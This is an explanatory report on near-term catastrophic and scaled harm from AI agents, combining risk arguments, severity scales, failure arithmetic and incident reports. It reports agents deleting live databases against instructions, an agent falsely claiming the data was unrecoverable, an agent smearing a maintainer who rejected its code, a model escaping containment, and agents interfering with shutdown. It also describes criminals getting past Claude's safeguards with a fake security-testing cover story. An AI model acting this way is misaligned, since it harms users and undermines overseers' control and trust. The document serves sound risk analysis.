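# Catastrophic AI risk and large-scale harm from autonomous agents: what the evidence shows about the near term

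## The two worries and how to measure them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an online account, with little human approval. Most agents run on a large language model, the same kind of program that powers chatbots. A chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent runs commands, sends emails or makes payments itself, then reads the result and picks its next step. Kalinich (2025), an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told the US Senate's banking committee that such systems were already booking travel, placing advertisements, writing code and making financial transactions with minimal oversight.

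This autonomy saves labour but leaves people less time to catch a mistake before it does damage. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a large expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes this shorter time to intervene among its warnings about agents. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* summarises the report.

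People have two worries about AI agents. The first is catastrophe, in which AI kills millions of people or people permanently lose the ability to correct it. The second is scaled harm, in which agents no more capable than today's do great damage because there are so many of them, through accidents, crime and actions that nobody approved. Many researchers hold both worries.

The classic argument for catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out its two theses. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. A sufficiently powerful system could therefore harm people without any malice. Grey and Segerie (2025), in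 *The AI Risk Spectrum*, explain that some researchers put this risk first, even if it is unlikely, because nobody can learn from an extinction and install better safeguards afterwards. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, complains of sensational voices on the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but also writes that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023."

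There are serious doubts about the takeover scenario. It requires a system that both tries to seize power and is capable of succeeding, and either condition can be doubted. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report said that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that experts are widely split on the odds, with some calling such scenarios implausible and others considering them likely enough to act on.

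### Harm without exceptional machines

The best short statement of the other worry is *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025). Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote it in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He sets aside models that outsmart human experts and considers what follows if models are merely cheap and do what they are told.

Carlini's main example is spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker poses as someone the victim knows, such as a boss or a bank. It works much better than mass spam, but a person has to spend hours or days researching each victim. That costs perhaps hundreds of dollars, so the attack is profitable only against rich targets. Many people are also unwilling to rob pensioners. A language model doesn't have that reluctance, and it can do the research in minutes and keep up a long correspondence with every victim at once.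 He notes that models had become about 100 times cheaper over three years. If the price falls far enough, the attack becomes profitable against everybody, even if it gets no more sophisticated.

The same economics apply to honest users. Companies will give models work that the models don't do quite well enough, because models cost so much less than staff. Carlini finds it entirely plausible that a billion dollars of harm will be spread across a few hundred million people, at a few dollars each. Losses that small rarely make the news or reach a court. He does not expect a single failure to cost billions, because firms will guard against that.

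He then places extinction on the same continuum as phishing, as a risk that arises once models become much more capable. He thinks it is less likely than the nearer harms and would come later, because any world that reaches it will have gone through them first. Policies against the nearer harms would then be practice for preventing extinction. He acknowledges that this argument would fail if models went from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks, leaving no time to practise. It could also fail if governments had the time but wasted it.

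Even if Carlini is right about the order, the nearer harm does not necessarily deserve more effort. A 1% chance of losing $10 trillion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100 billion. His point is stronger as advice about persuasion (start with what people will believe) than as a ranking of dangers.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a model with strong biological skills and little else could help a malicious expert make a new weapon. Much of the public argument is instead about artificial general intelligence, a system able to do nearly everything a person can, and sceptics of that idea often dismiss catastrophe along with it. Progress so far has been uneven, with superhuman results in some fields and poor ones in others, so the first society-wide disasters may come from a system that is excellent in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere.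 Such a disaster would be a catastrophe because of its death toll, even though no AI had taken over. The essay says that loss of control, by contrast, does depend on general intelligence, but this is true only of extreme cases, because small and brief losses of control have already happened.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Kasirzadeh argues that scaled harm could itself grow into an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and distinguishes two routes to such a catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, ends or cripples civilisation. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken the systems that let societies recover, until a trigger that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

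Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from the study of complex systems. A disturbance, such as a bug in one model, spreads to other systems that depend on that model's output. It grows because those systems build on the error or feed it back to its source. Past some threshold, the whole network shifts abruptly into another state, as glass under rising pressure holds and then shatters. She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment reinforce one another. She leaves the question of where the thresholds lie to others. That is the weak point of the hypothesis for now, because without knowing the thresholds, nobody can tell a society near collapse from one that is coping.

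Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a dominant superpower, an overnight leap in capability or an insatiable machine. His argument requires three claims to be true: AI causes several distinct harms, the harms make one another much worse, and the combined result is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales supports by considering what would weaken a society's ability to respond to any problem. Inequality breeds unrest and weakens the state. A run of emergencies uses up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people can buy their way out of the damage and lose interest in repairing it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree that a problem exists.

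The accumulating route can end in the decisive one, because a society in that condition would be easier to take over. Its AI systems might already hold much of the power, so a hostile system would need less skill to seize the rest, and fewer people would be able to notice.

Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately focuses on the interactions that make things worse. He acknowledges that other interactions could reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents later harm. Neither paper shows which kind will dominate. They do establish that a large total harm is not enough to make an accumulating catastrophe. A billion dollars in losses spread over a few hundred million people is scaled harm, but it becomes accumulating catastrophe only if it leaves those people or their institutions less able to withstand the next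 shock.

### A scale for harm

Comparing a deleted database with a pandemic requires fixed meanings for words like "severe" and "catastrophic". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The survey's rubric offers a usable scale covering ten areas of harm, including infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms. Injury to people and financial loss are the easiest of these to count.

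| Level | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

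The money column skips from $10 billion to $100 billion because Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for catastrophe after pilot testing. The original draft set it at $10 billion, but the testing showed that some of the risks on the list already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. The team left the level below unchanged, and they point out that a $50 billion loss now has no level. For a loss in that range, the dollar figure is more informative than either neighboring label.

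The columns also do not match each other well. The bottom row equates 1 million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, so an event can count as catastrophic on financial losses alone while being far less severe than a million deaths. Less tangible harms are even harder to compare. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule, which is also in the bottom row, might belong with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million.

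The threshold is also ambiguous about time. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes it as applying to an event, but the experts were estimating how severe the harm from each type of risk would be over five years. If they counted the total over that period, a steady $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion without any single disaster. This matters a good deal for scaled harm, which tends to accumulate gradually.

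Other writers use a much higher threshold. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harm that affects about 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, but from which humanity can recover. Two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely if one means $100 billion in damage and the other means something on the scale of the Black Death.

### Degrees of lost control

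The term "loss of control" has the same problem. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses it to mean that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that includes a current agent ignoring an instruction. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and no product on the market fits that description.

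Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works to see what people describe when they write about loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate the harm. They ranked those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun), and proposed three degrees of loss of control.

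Deviation is a small harm that people can easily contain. Stix and colleagues place two real cases in this category: a coding agent that wiped a company's live database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult and expensive to stop, but people do stop it. An example would be an AI system that locks administrators out of critical infrastructure until they take the machines offline and slowly rebuild. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction.

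The line between deviation and the bounded kind is about $1.4 billion, the US government's 2011 threshold for a nationally significant cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. That amount falls within "severe" on the survey's scale. Of the 12 priced scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict. The least expensive was priced at about $30 billion, which falls between the survey's top two levels.

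Stix and colleagues conclude that deviation should not count as loss of control, because none of the concrete scenarios in the literature is that small. This is not a very good reason, since people who write scenarios choose dramatic ones, and the absence of minor cases may reflect only that. It is simpler to use "loss of control" for the whole range and state the degree each time.

A second problem is that they had no separate measure of persistence and used the same dollar estimate for both axes. Their chart therefore cannot show a group of agents with high persistence and low severity, such as one that quietly keeps itself running on stolen computers and is hard to remove but has so far done little damage. They do recognise this possibility in the text, where they write that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" and that the moment when people lose control may be hard to pinpoint,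 especially in advance. They add that some of today's deviations may be early warnings of something larger.

### Adding up small failures

How far is ordinary malfunction from catastrophe? A simple formula gives a first answer:

Expected loss = number of tasks × failure rate × unrecovered loss per failure

Only unrecovered loss counts, so if a backup restores the deleted files in an hour, the loss is an hour's work rather than the value of the files.

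The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose agents perform 10 million tasks a day, one task in a million goes seriously wrong, and each serious failure costs an unrecoverable $5,000. That makes ten serious failures and $50,000 in losses a day, or about $18 million a year. On the survey's scale this harm is "substantial," but $100 billion is about 5,500 times as much.

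This seemingly comfortable gap could shrink a lot, because the estimate multiplies three factors and each can change. If each grew tenfold, to 100 million tasks a day, one failure in 100,000 tasks and $50,000 per failure, the loss would be about $18 billion a year, or some $91 billion over five years. Tenfold growth is not extreme for a technology that is spreading rapidly. Anyone arguing that accidents will or will not become catastrophic therefore has to address all three numbers, and good public figures for the failure rate are scarce.

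The formula gives only the average loss. How much worse a bad year can be depends on whether the failures are independent. The first version of the example has about 3,650 failures a year. If each has a separate cause, the total varies little from year to year. The standard deviation is about 60 failures, so in 19 years out of 20 the loss falls between roughly $17.7 million and $18.8 million. A $100 billion loss would take 20 million failures in a year. Chance alone will never produce that many, because the random variation across thousands of independent failures mostly cancels out.

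Agents, however, are often copies. Thousands of companies may run the same model, with the same flaw, and receive the same faulty update on the same morning. This is correlated failure, and a small amount of it changes the picture. For N tasks with failure rate p, and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√( N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) )

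With N at 3.65 billion tasks a year, the last bracket dominates unless ρ is tiny. A correlation of one in a million raises the standard deviation from 60 failures to about 3,650, as large as the average.

In an extreme case, the agents would work perfectly except that, once in about 2,700 years, a shared fault would make every task on a single day go wrong. The average loss would still be $18 million a year, but that day would cost $50 billion, and a second day would bring the total to $100 billion. If engineers stopped the agents within an hour, the loss would be about $2 billion. The harm from correlated failure therefore depends on how many agents share the fault, how fast people can stop them, and how much of what the agents did can be undone.

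An attacker can deliberately create a common cause of many failures. Carlini imagines a bank whose model approves business loans, and an attacker who finds a string of nonsense text that makes the model approve a loan. The same string would work on every application, and thousands of fraudulent loans of a few million dollars each would add up to billions. Human loan officers also make mistakes, but no single sentence would make all of them approve the same fraud.

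Insurers have taken this up because, as Kalinich told Reinsurance News, their business depends on losses not happening all at once. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, he also said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from an error at one AI provider. He co-wrote a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The report describes a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses, which is the catastrophic threshold. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* makes clear that this is a risk scenario, not a forecast.

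These warnings share some authors and come from people with insurance to sell, but they have some support from elsewhere. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports that a competing broker sees the same danger of simultaneous losses across industries and countries. The European Systemic Risk Board, a public body that monitors threats to the financial system, has no insurance to sell. Its study warns that a handful of AI providers form single points of failure and that similar models expose many firms to the same errors, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. All of these sources describe a mechanism for correlated losses, but none gives a measured value for the correlation.

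### Incidents, tests and forecasts

An incident proves that something can happen outside the laboratory, with real users and the safeguards actually in place. It also sets a minimum for the damage. But incidents alone can't show how often AI causes harm. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Nobody knows how many uses of AI those cases came from, and without that number, a rising count may mean worse systems, more use or more diligent reporting. The lack of a recorded catastrophe is also little reassurance, since the systems people worry about most may not exist yet.

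Tests do have a denominator, because researchers choose how many times to run them. They can show what a system can do and how often it does it under set conditions, but rare failures are still hard to find. If 1,000 runs produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, and at 10 million tasks a day, even that rate would mean ten serious failures daily. Test scenarios can also be unrealistic, and may provoke behavior that would never arise in normal use. They may also hide behavior that would arise, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as AI Governance Tracker's summary notes. And a test can turn into an incident, as when an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

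For events with no precedent, we have only forecasts, which show what informed people believe at a given date. Saeri and colleagues write that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies." Experts can base estimates for cybercrime on a long record of losses, but they have no such record for an AI system permanently escaping human control. Their experts disagreed more about risks without a track record, and most sharply about how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes.

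## Agents in everyday use: deleted data, outages and a smear

Most of the best-known accidents with AI agents have happened to programmers, because many programmers let agents run commands on systems that customers depend on. A software company normally separates its production system, which is live, from a test system, where mistakes don't affect customers. In a typical accident, the agent deletes something from the production system.

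### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business network SaaStr, spent 12 days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-English requests. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it could still write to the production database, and it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. AgentVault (2026), a company blog, puts the incident first in its list of agent disasters. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would keep test and production databases apart.

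In the end, Lemkin lost some time, which probably counts as "negligible" (under $10,000) on the expert survey's severity scale. The loss could have been larger if he had believed the agent's report and started over.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the whole production database and every backup at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent was running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had misinterpreted a routine task. The deletion took nine seconds, too short for anyone to intervene, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent's credentials must have covered the backups as well as the live data. The OECD's entry, an AI-generated summary from 27 April, calls the data loss significant but was written too early to establish how much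 PocketOS eventually recovered. A 30-hour outage would probably cost a specialised software firm and its customers between $10,000 and $1 million, which is "minor" on the scale.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar error in July 2026. It destroyed a developer's production database after mistaking it for a test one, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). The title, which means "The database is destroyed. I am to blame", is the message the model sent afterwards. The developer had given the agent unlimited permissions, and the backups restored only part of the data. The loss is painful for one developer but hard to rate above "minor". The AI Incident Database lists a similar case at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, where a Claude Code agent reportedly deleted production data.

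### Thirteen hours at Amazon

The most disputed accident happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. In mid-December 2025, engineers there let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports both their account and Amazon's.

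The two sides agree that the damage was small. The interruption hit Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of the two mainland China regions among Amazon's 39 worldwide. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The loss was probably negligible, or minor if the engineers' time counts. Amazon employees also described a second accident involving another Amazon agent, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

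Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause. Amazon blames "user error, not AI error". It says that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its agents as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. It also reported that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

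Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion. But its comparison of Kiro with any other tool is incomplete, because an ordinary script deletes a system only if a person has written or run that command, whereas Kiro chose deletion as its way of carrying out another request. A person might have made the same choice, and peer review exists to catch such choices. After the accident, AWS made peer review mandatory for changes to production. Peer review is a standard remedy for user error, so this step fits Amazon's explanation, although The Decoder sees tension between the two. The step fits less well with Amazon's statement that AI was involved only by coincidence if engineers had been letting agents skip a check that people's own changes normally had to pass.

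### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free charting library that scientists and programmers use worldwide. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, turned it down because the project wanted a person behind each contribution. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and of guarding his own position.

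The agent's operator, who has stayed anonymous, later said they had set it up to contribute to scientific software with very little supervision. They said they neither asked for the attack nor read it before the agent published it. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, since a person could have ordered the post and blamed the agent. The AI Incident Database therefore sensibly uses "allegedly" in the title of its entry on the case.

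The smear counts as "negligible" on both columns of the severity scale because nobody was injured and no money was lost. Neither column captures the main concern, which is that agents make personal attacks easy, much as Carlini expects them to do for spear phishing. Shambaugh had the standing to answer in public, but someone with fewer allies would have a harder time, as would a hundred people targeted in the same week.

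### What the model got wrong and what people had allowed

In each of these accidents, the model ignored an instruction, misread a task, confused two databases or responded to a rejection with an attack. But the damage from a deletion depended mostly on decisions people had made beforehand. Replit's agent wiped Lemkin's live database, but he could restore it and lost little. PocketOS's agent also wiped a live database, but the company had left its backups where the agent could reach them and was down for 30 hours.

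Lemkin's freeze failed because it was only text in a conversation, and nothing in the system enforced it. George Spafford, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, makes the same point about company rules: "Written corporate policies cannot physically stop an agent from making a destructive error." A permission setting can stop such an error because the database rejects the command whatever the model does.

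Such limits can leave most of an agent's work unaffected. The team that runs Kiro now has an agent investigate the team's alarms at night, and Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's actions only read data. People need to restrict or approve the rest, about one action in 32. In his example, the agent diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the engineer on duty. An agent that writes code would need limits on a much larger share of its actions, since its job is to change things, and people who have to approve every change soon stop reading what they approve.

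The smear is harder to prevent with access controls. The agent needed only an account on a code-sharing site and somewhere to publish, ordinary permissions that millions of people have. The operator could have insisted on reading each post first, but that would have removed the autonomy they wanted. For this kind of harm, the model's own behaviour and its initial instructions matter more than access controls.

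Claude Opus 5 made much the same kind of error as the older model that wiped PocketOS's data. One case is not enough to tell whether Opus 5 makes this error less often, as might be expected of a better model. That comparison would require counts of both accidents and uses for each model.

### Counting accidents

Public collections of incidents vary widely in size. In October, Mawson reported in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026) that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. These include deleted files, but also cyber intrusions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls, so not all 30 are everyday accidents. The online index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has over 7,000 entries, but it covers security incidents with generative AI in general, including chatbots that take no actions.

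The AI Incident Database is larger than the Vienna collection but mostly covers other kinds of incident. By September 2026 its numbering had reached 1,697, an entry about a police officer who used licence-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the same incidents by type, making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the systems involved, and 51% of incidents are intentional. The repository warns that a language model does the sorting and that the public and experts submit the reports voluntarily. A rise in fraud alone could therefore make the total climb steeply, even if agents deleted databases no more often than before.

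The data-security company Cyera published the count that best fits accidents without an attacker. Its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviews 7,246 records from sources such as news reports, developer forums and other databases, and lists 344 verified cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026. Of those, 188 involved no outside attacker. Cyera chose the definition and judged which cases met it. It also had a reason to want a high number, because its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes the launch of Agent Guardian, a product aimed at this problem. But Cyera rejected more than 95% of the records, which a company interested only in a big number would not have done.

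Cyera attributed 59 cases to poor access control, bypassed safeguards or agents that gained privileges they should not have had, according to NHI Mgmt Group. That count may understate the role of permissions, because a category such as data destruction describes the result, and a deletion that excessive permissions made possible could easily be counted there instead.

The AI Incident Database numbers incidents and reports separately, so that an event with several reports is counted only once. The smear has six reports, and a Chinese espionage campaign has 34. The newest report in September 2026 was number 7,977, and counting reports instead of incidents would have overstated the number of events nearly fivefold. Another vendor, Enkrypt AI, also keeps one record per event in its *Agent Incident Registry* and leaves out anything it cannot verify.

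Grouping events can also hide how many occurred. Mawson mentions that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. That is more than the total number of incidents in the Vienna collection, which must either count such a disclosure as one incident or leave it out.

### Missing cases and false ones

Under-reporting probably distorts the record more than double counting does. AWS wrote an internal report on the Kiro accident but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The public knows about the accident because four people talked to a newspaper. Most companies have no duty to disclose a deleted database, and they have strong reasons not to tell customers about it.

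Surveys of companies suggest that the collections miss many incidents. According to Claw Times, 65% of organisations surveyed by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security had at least one security incident caused by AI agents in the previous year, and 35% of these reported financial losses. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers another report, in which four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI-written code.

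These figures should be discounted heavily because Token Security has a commercial interest in the subject, respondents decide for themselves what counts as an incident, and AI-written code can cause an outage long after a person has approved it. Even so, if only 1% of 100,000 companies had a real accident in a year, there would be 1,000 accidents, more than five times Cyera's total for almost three years.

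Investigators may know that an agent caused an accident without knowing why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the existing incident databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Without it, investigators struggle to tell whether an agent misread an instruction or ignored it. Sometimes they do not know whose agent it was. An October 2026 post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of unusual agent activity on the public internet, describes apparent agents searching old newspapers, with both the model and the operator unknown.

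Some reports wrongly blame an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, after the production company gave it access to a server. The loss amounted to hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from November to 2027. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that the cause was human and that the backup had failed. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that her first remarks did not quite rule out AI involvement. TV4's own investigation then found no AI involvement, as Priestley reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). TV4 has an interest in that finding, but nobody has publicly produced evidence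 against it. An agent probably didn't delete the season, but a database that had copied the first headlines would still list it as an agent accident.

Even a perfect list of accidents wouldn't show how often they happen relative to how much AI is used. AgentVault, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that documented AI incidents rose 56%, from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024. But if the use of AI grew faster than that, incidents per use went down.

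The number of tasks would not be enough on its own either, because people delete databases too, and the agents' error rate should be compared with theirs. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. A company of its size has the records to make that comparison, but for the result to be useful to anyone else, Amazon would have to publish both error rates, how hard the tasks were and how much damage each mistake did.

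### What would make an accident severe

A "severe" loss on the survey's scale starts at $100 million. Cyera's 188 cases would have reached that total only if they had cost an average of about $530,000 each after any recovery, and the accidents described here look much smaller. Many more such accidents would eventually reach $100 million, for instance 1,000 a year at $100,000 each, but companies would notice the losses growing and could tighten permissions in the meantime.

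A single accident could be severe if the agent controlled something on which thousands of companies depend. AWS had revenue of $35.6 billion in its latest quarter when GeekWire covered the dispute, or about $16 million an hour. Kiro's interruption lasted 13 hours, and AWS's revenue over that time would be roughly $210 million, not counting customers' losses. An interruption that long could therefore be severe if it hit all of AWS's main services everywhere, although AWS divides its cloud into regions partly to stop one failure from spreading that far.

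In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. No AI agent was responsible, but an agent no more capable than today's could make the same mistake if it had permission to send out such updates.

Agents that repair other systems deserve particular attention because they act when something is already broken. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Some engineers want agents to respond first to every outage and to call a person only when they are stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares this to automating the controls of a live system with the most complex software people have ever built, and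 he expects strange new failures. His forecast is plausible, but it isn't based on an accident rate, and faster repairs would also shorten many ordinary outages.

The damage then depends on whether anyone can stop the agent in time. For *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, there was no stop. Where a stop would have been possible, agents, unlike most other systems, mainly lacked the technical means to be halted rather than someone with the legal authority to halt them. His data have the same biases as any collection of reported incidents, but the finding fits PocketOS, where no person could have reached a stop button within nine seconds. Only a limit set beforehand would have helped, such as a delay on large deletions or a backup the agent could not erase.

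All of these agents were working on business software and websites, where failures lose money, waste time or damage reputations. If an agent made the same mistake of confusing a live system with a test one in a hospital's medication records or in ambulance dispatch software, people could die before anyone restored the data.

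## Criminals and spies who use agents to hack

The agents in those accidents harmed the people they were working for, but other agents do damage because the people running them want it. Much of what the public knows about such attacks comes from Anthropic, which can investigate how people use its Claude models and has published several accounts of misuse since 2025. Anthropic has mixed motives in publishing these accounts, since in each one it admits that criminals got past its safeguards but also advertises how capable its models are.

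### One extortionist and 17 organisations

In the summer of 2025 a single criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and more in a few cases.

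The agent did work that a gang would normally divide among several people. It looked for weak points, helped break into networks, copied files, read the victims' financial records to judge how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied the goal, standing instructions and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic gave no percentage for the agent's share of the work and no figure for ransoms paid. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, which is "substantial" on the expert survey's scale. The victims probably paid much less in ransoms, but they also had to pay for investigators, lawyers and repairs.

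### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of each intrusion.

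People chose the targets and decided when the agents could go from looking at a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into the network, and which data to keep. In one example, an agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, then a person reviewed the result in five to 20 minutes.

The agents made many errors. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the spies had to check its findings. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

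The 80 to 90% figure depends on what counts as work. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the hardest part was building the framework, the software that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude, and that people did this. Counting their labour would lower the AI's share. But the group only had to build the framework once, and could then spread that labour over every later target. Klein thought the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

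Outside researchers had several complaints. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. Without them, defenders could not tell whether they had also been victims, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps the recipients somewhat, but it does not help small companies that did not receive them, and the public still cannot check Anthropic's account.

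In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and thought existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed in the same article that the individual attacks were trivial, but thought critics who stopped there had missed that an AI running the sequence was new. *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, in The Stack, reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. LeCun worked for a competitor of Anthropic, and even if Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, that doesn't show that it did.

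Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected that the Chinese state hackers wanted to be seen, because they could have used a private model but chose an American one whose maker was likely to notice. If she is right, the campaign is a poor guide to how spies normally work.

### What had changed by September 2026

Anthropic's next large collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and makes the dispute over one percentage less important. The table lists its main hacking cases alongside the two from 2025.

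| Operation | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Lone extortionist, 2025 | At least 17 in a month | Ransom demands, mostly $75,000 to $500,000 |
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | About 30 | A handful of break-ins |
| Russian espionage | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records from another victim |
| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | About 50 | Data or access at a school-technology company, a retailer and a government agency |
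| Lone French-speaking activist | 42 | Access to at least 14, including political data |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | No total published | Data on about 200 companies through one supplier, and on thousands through another |

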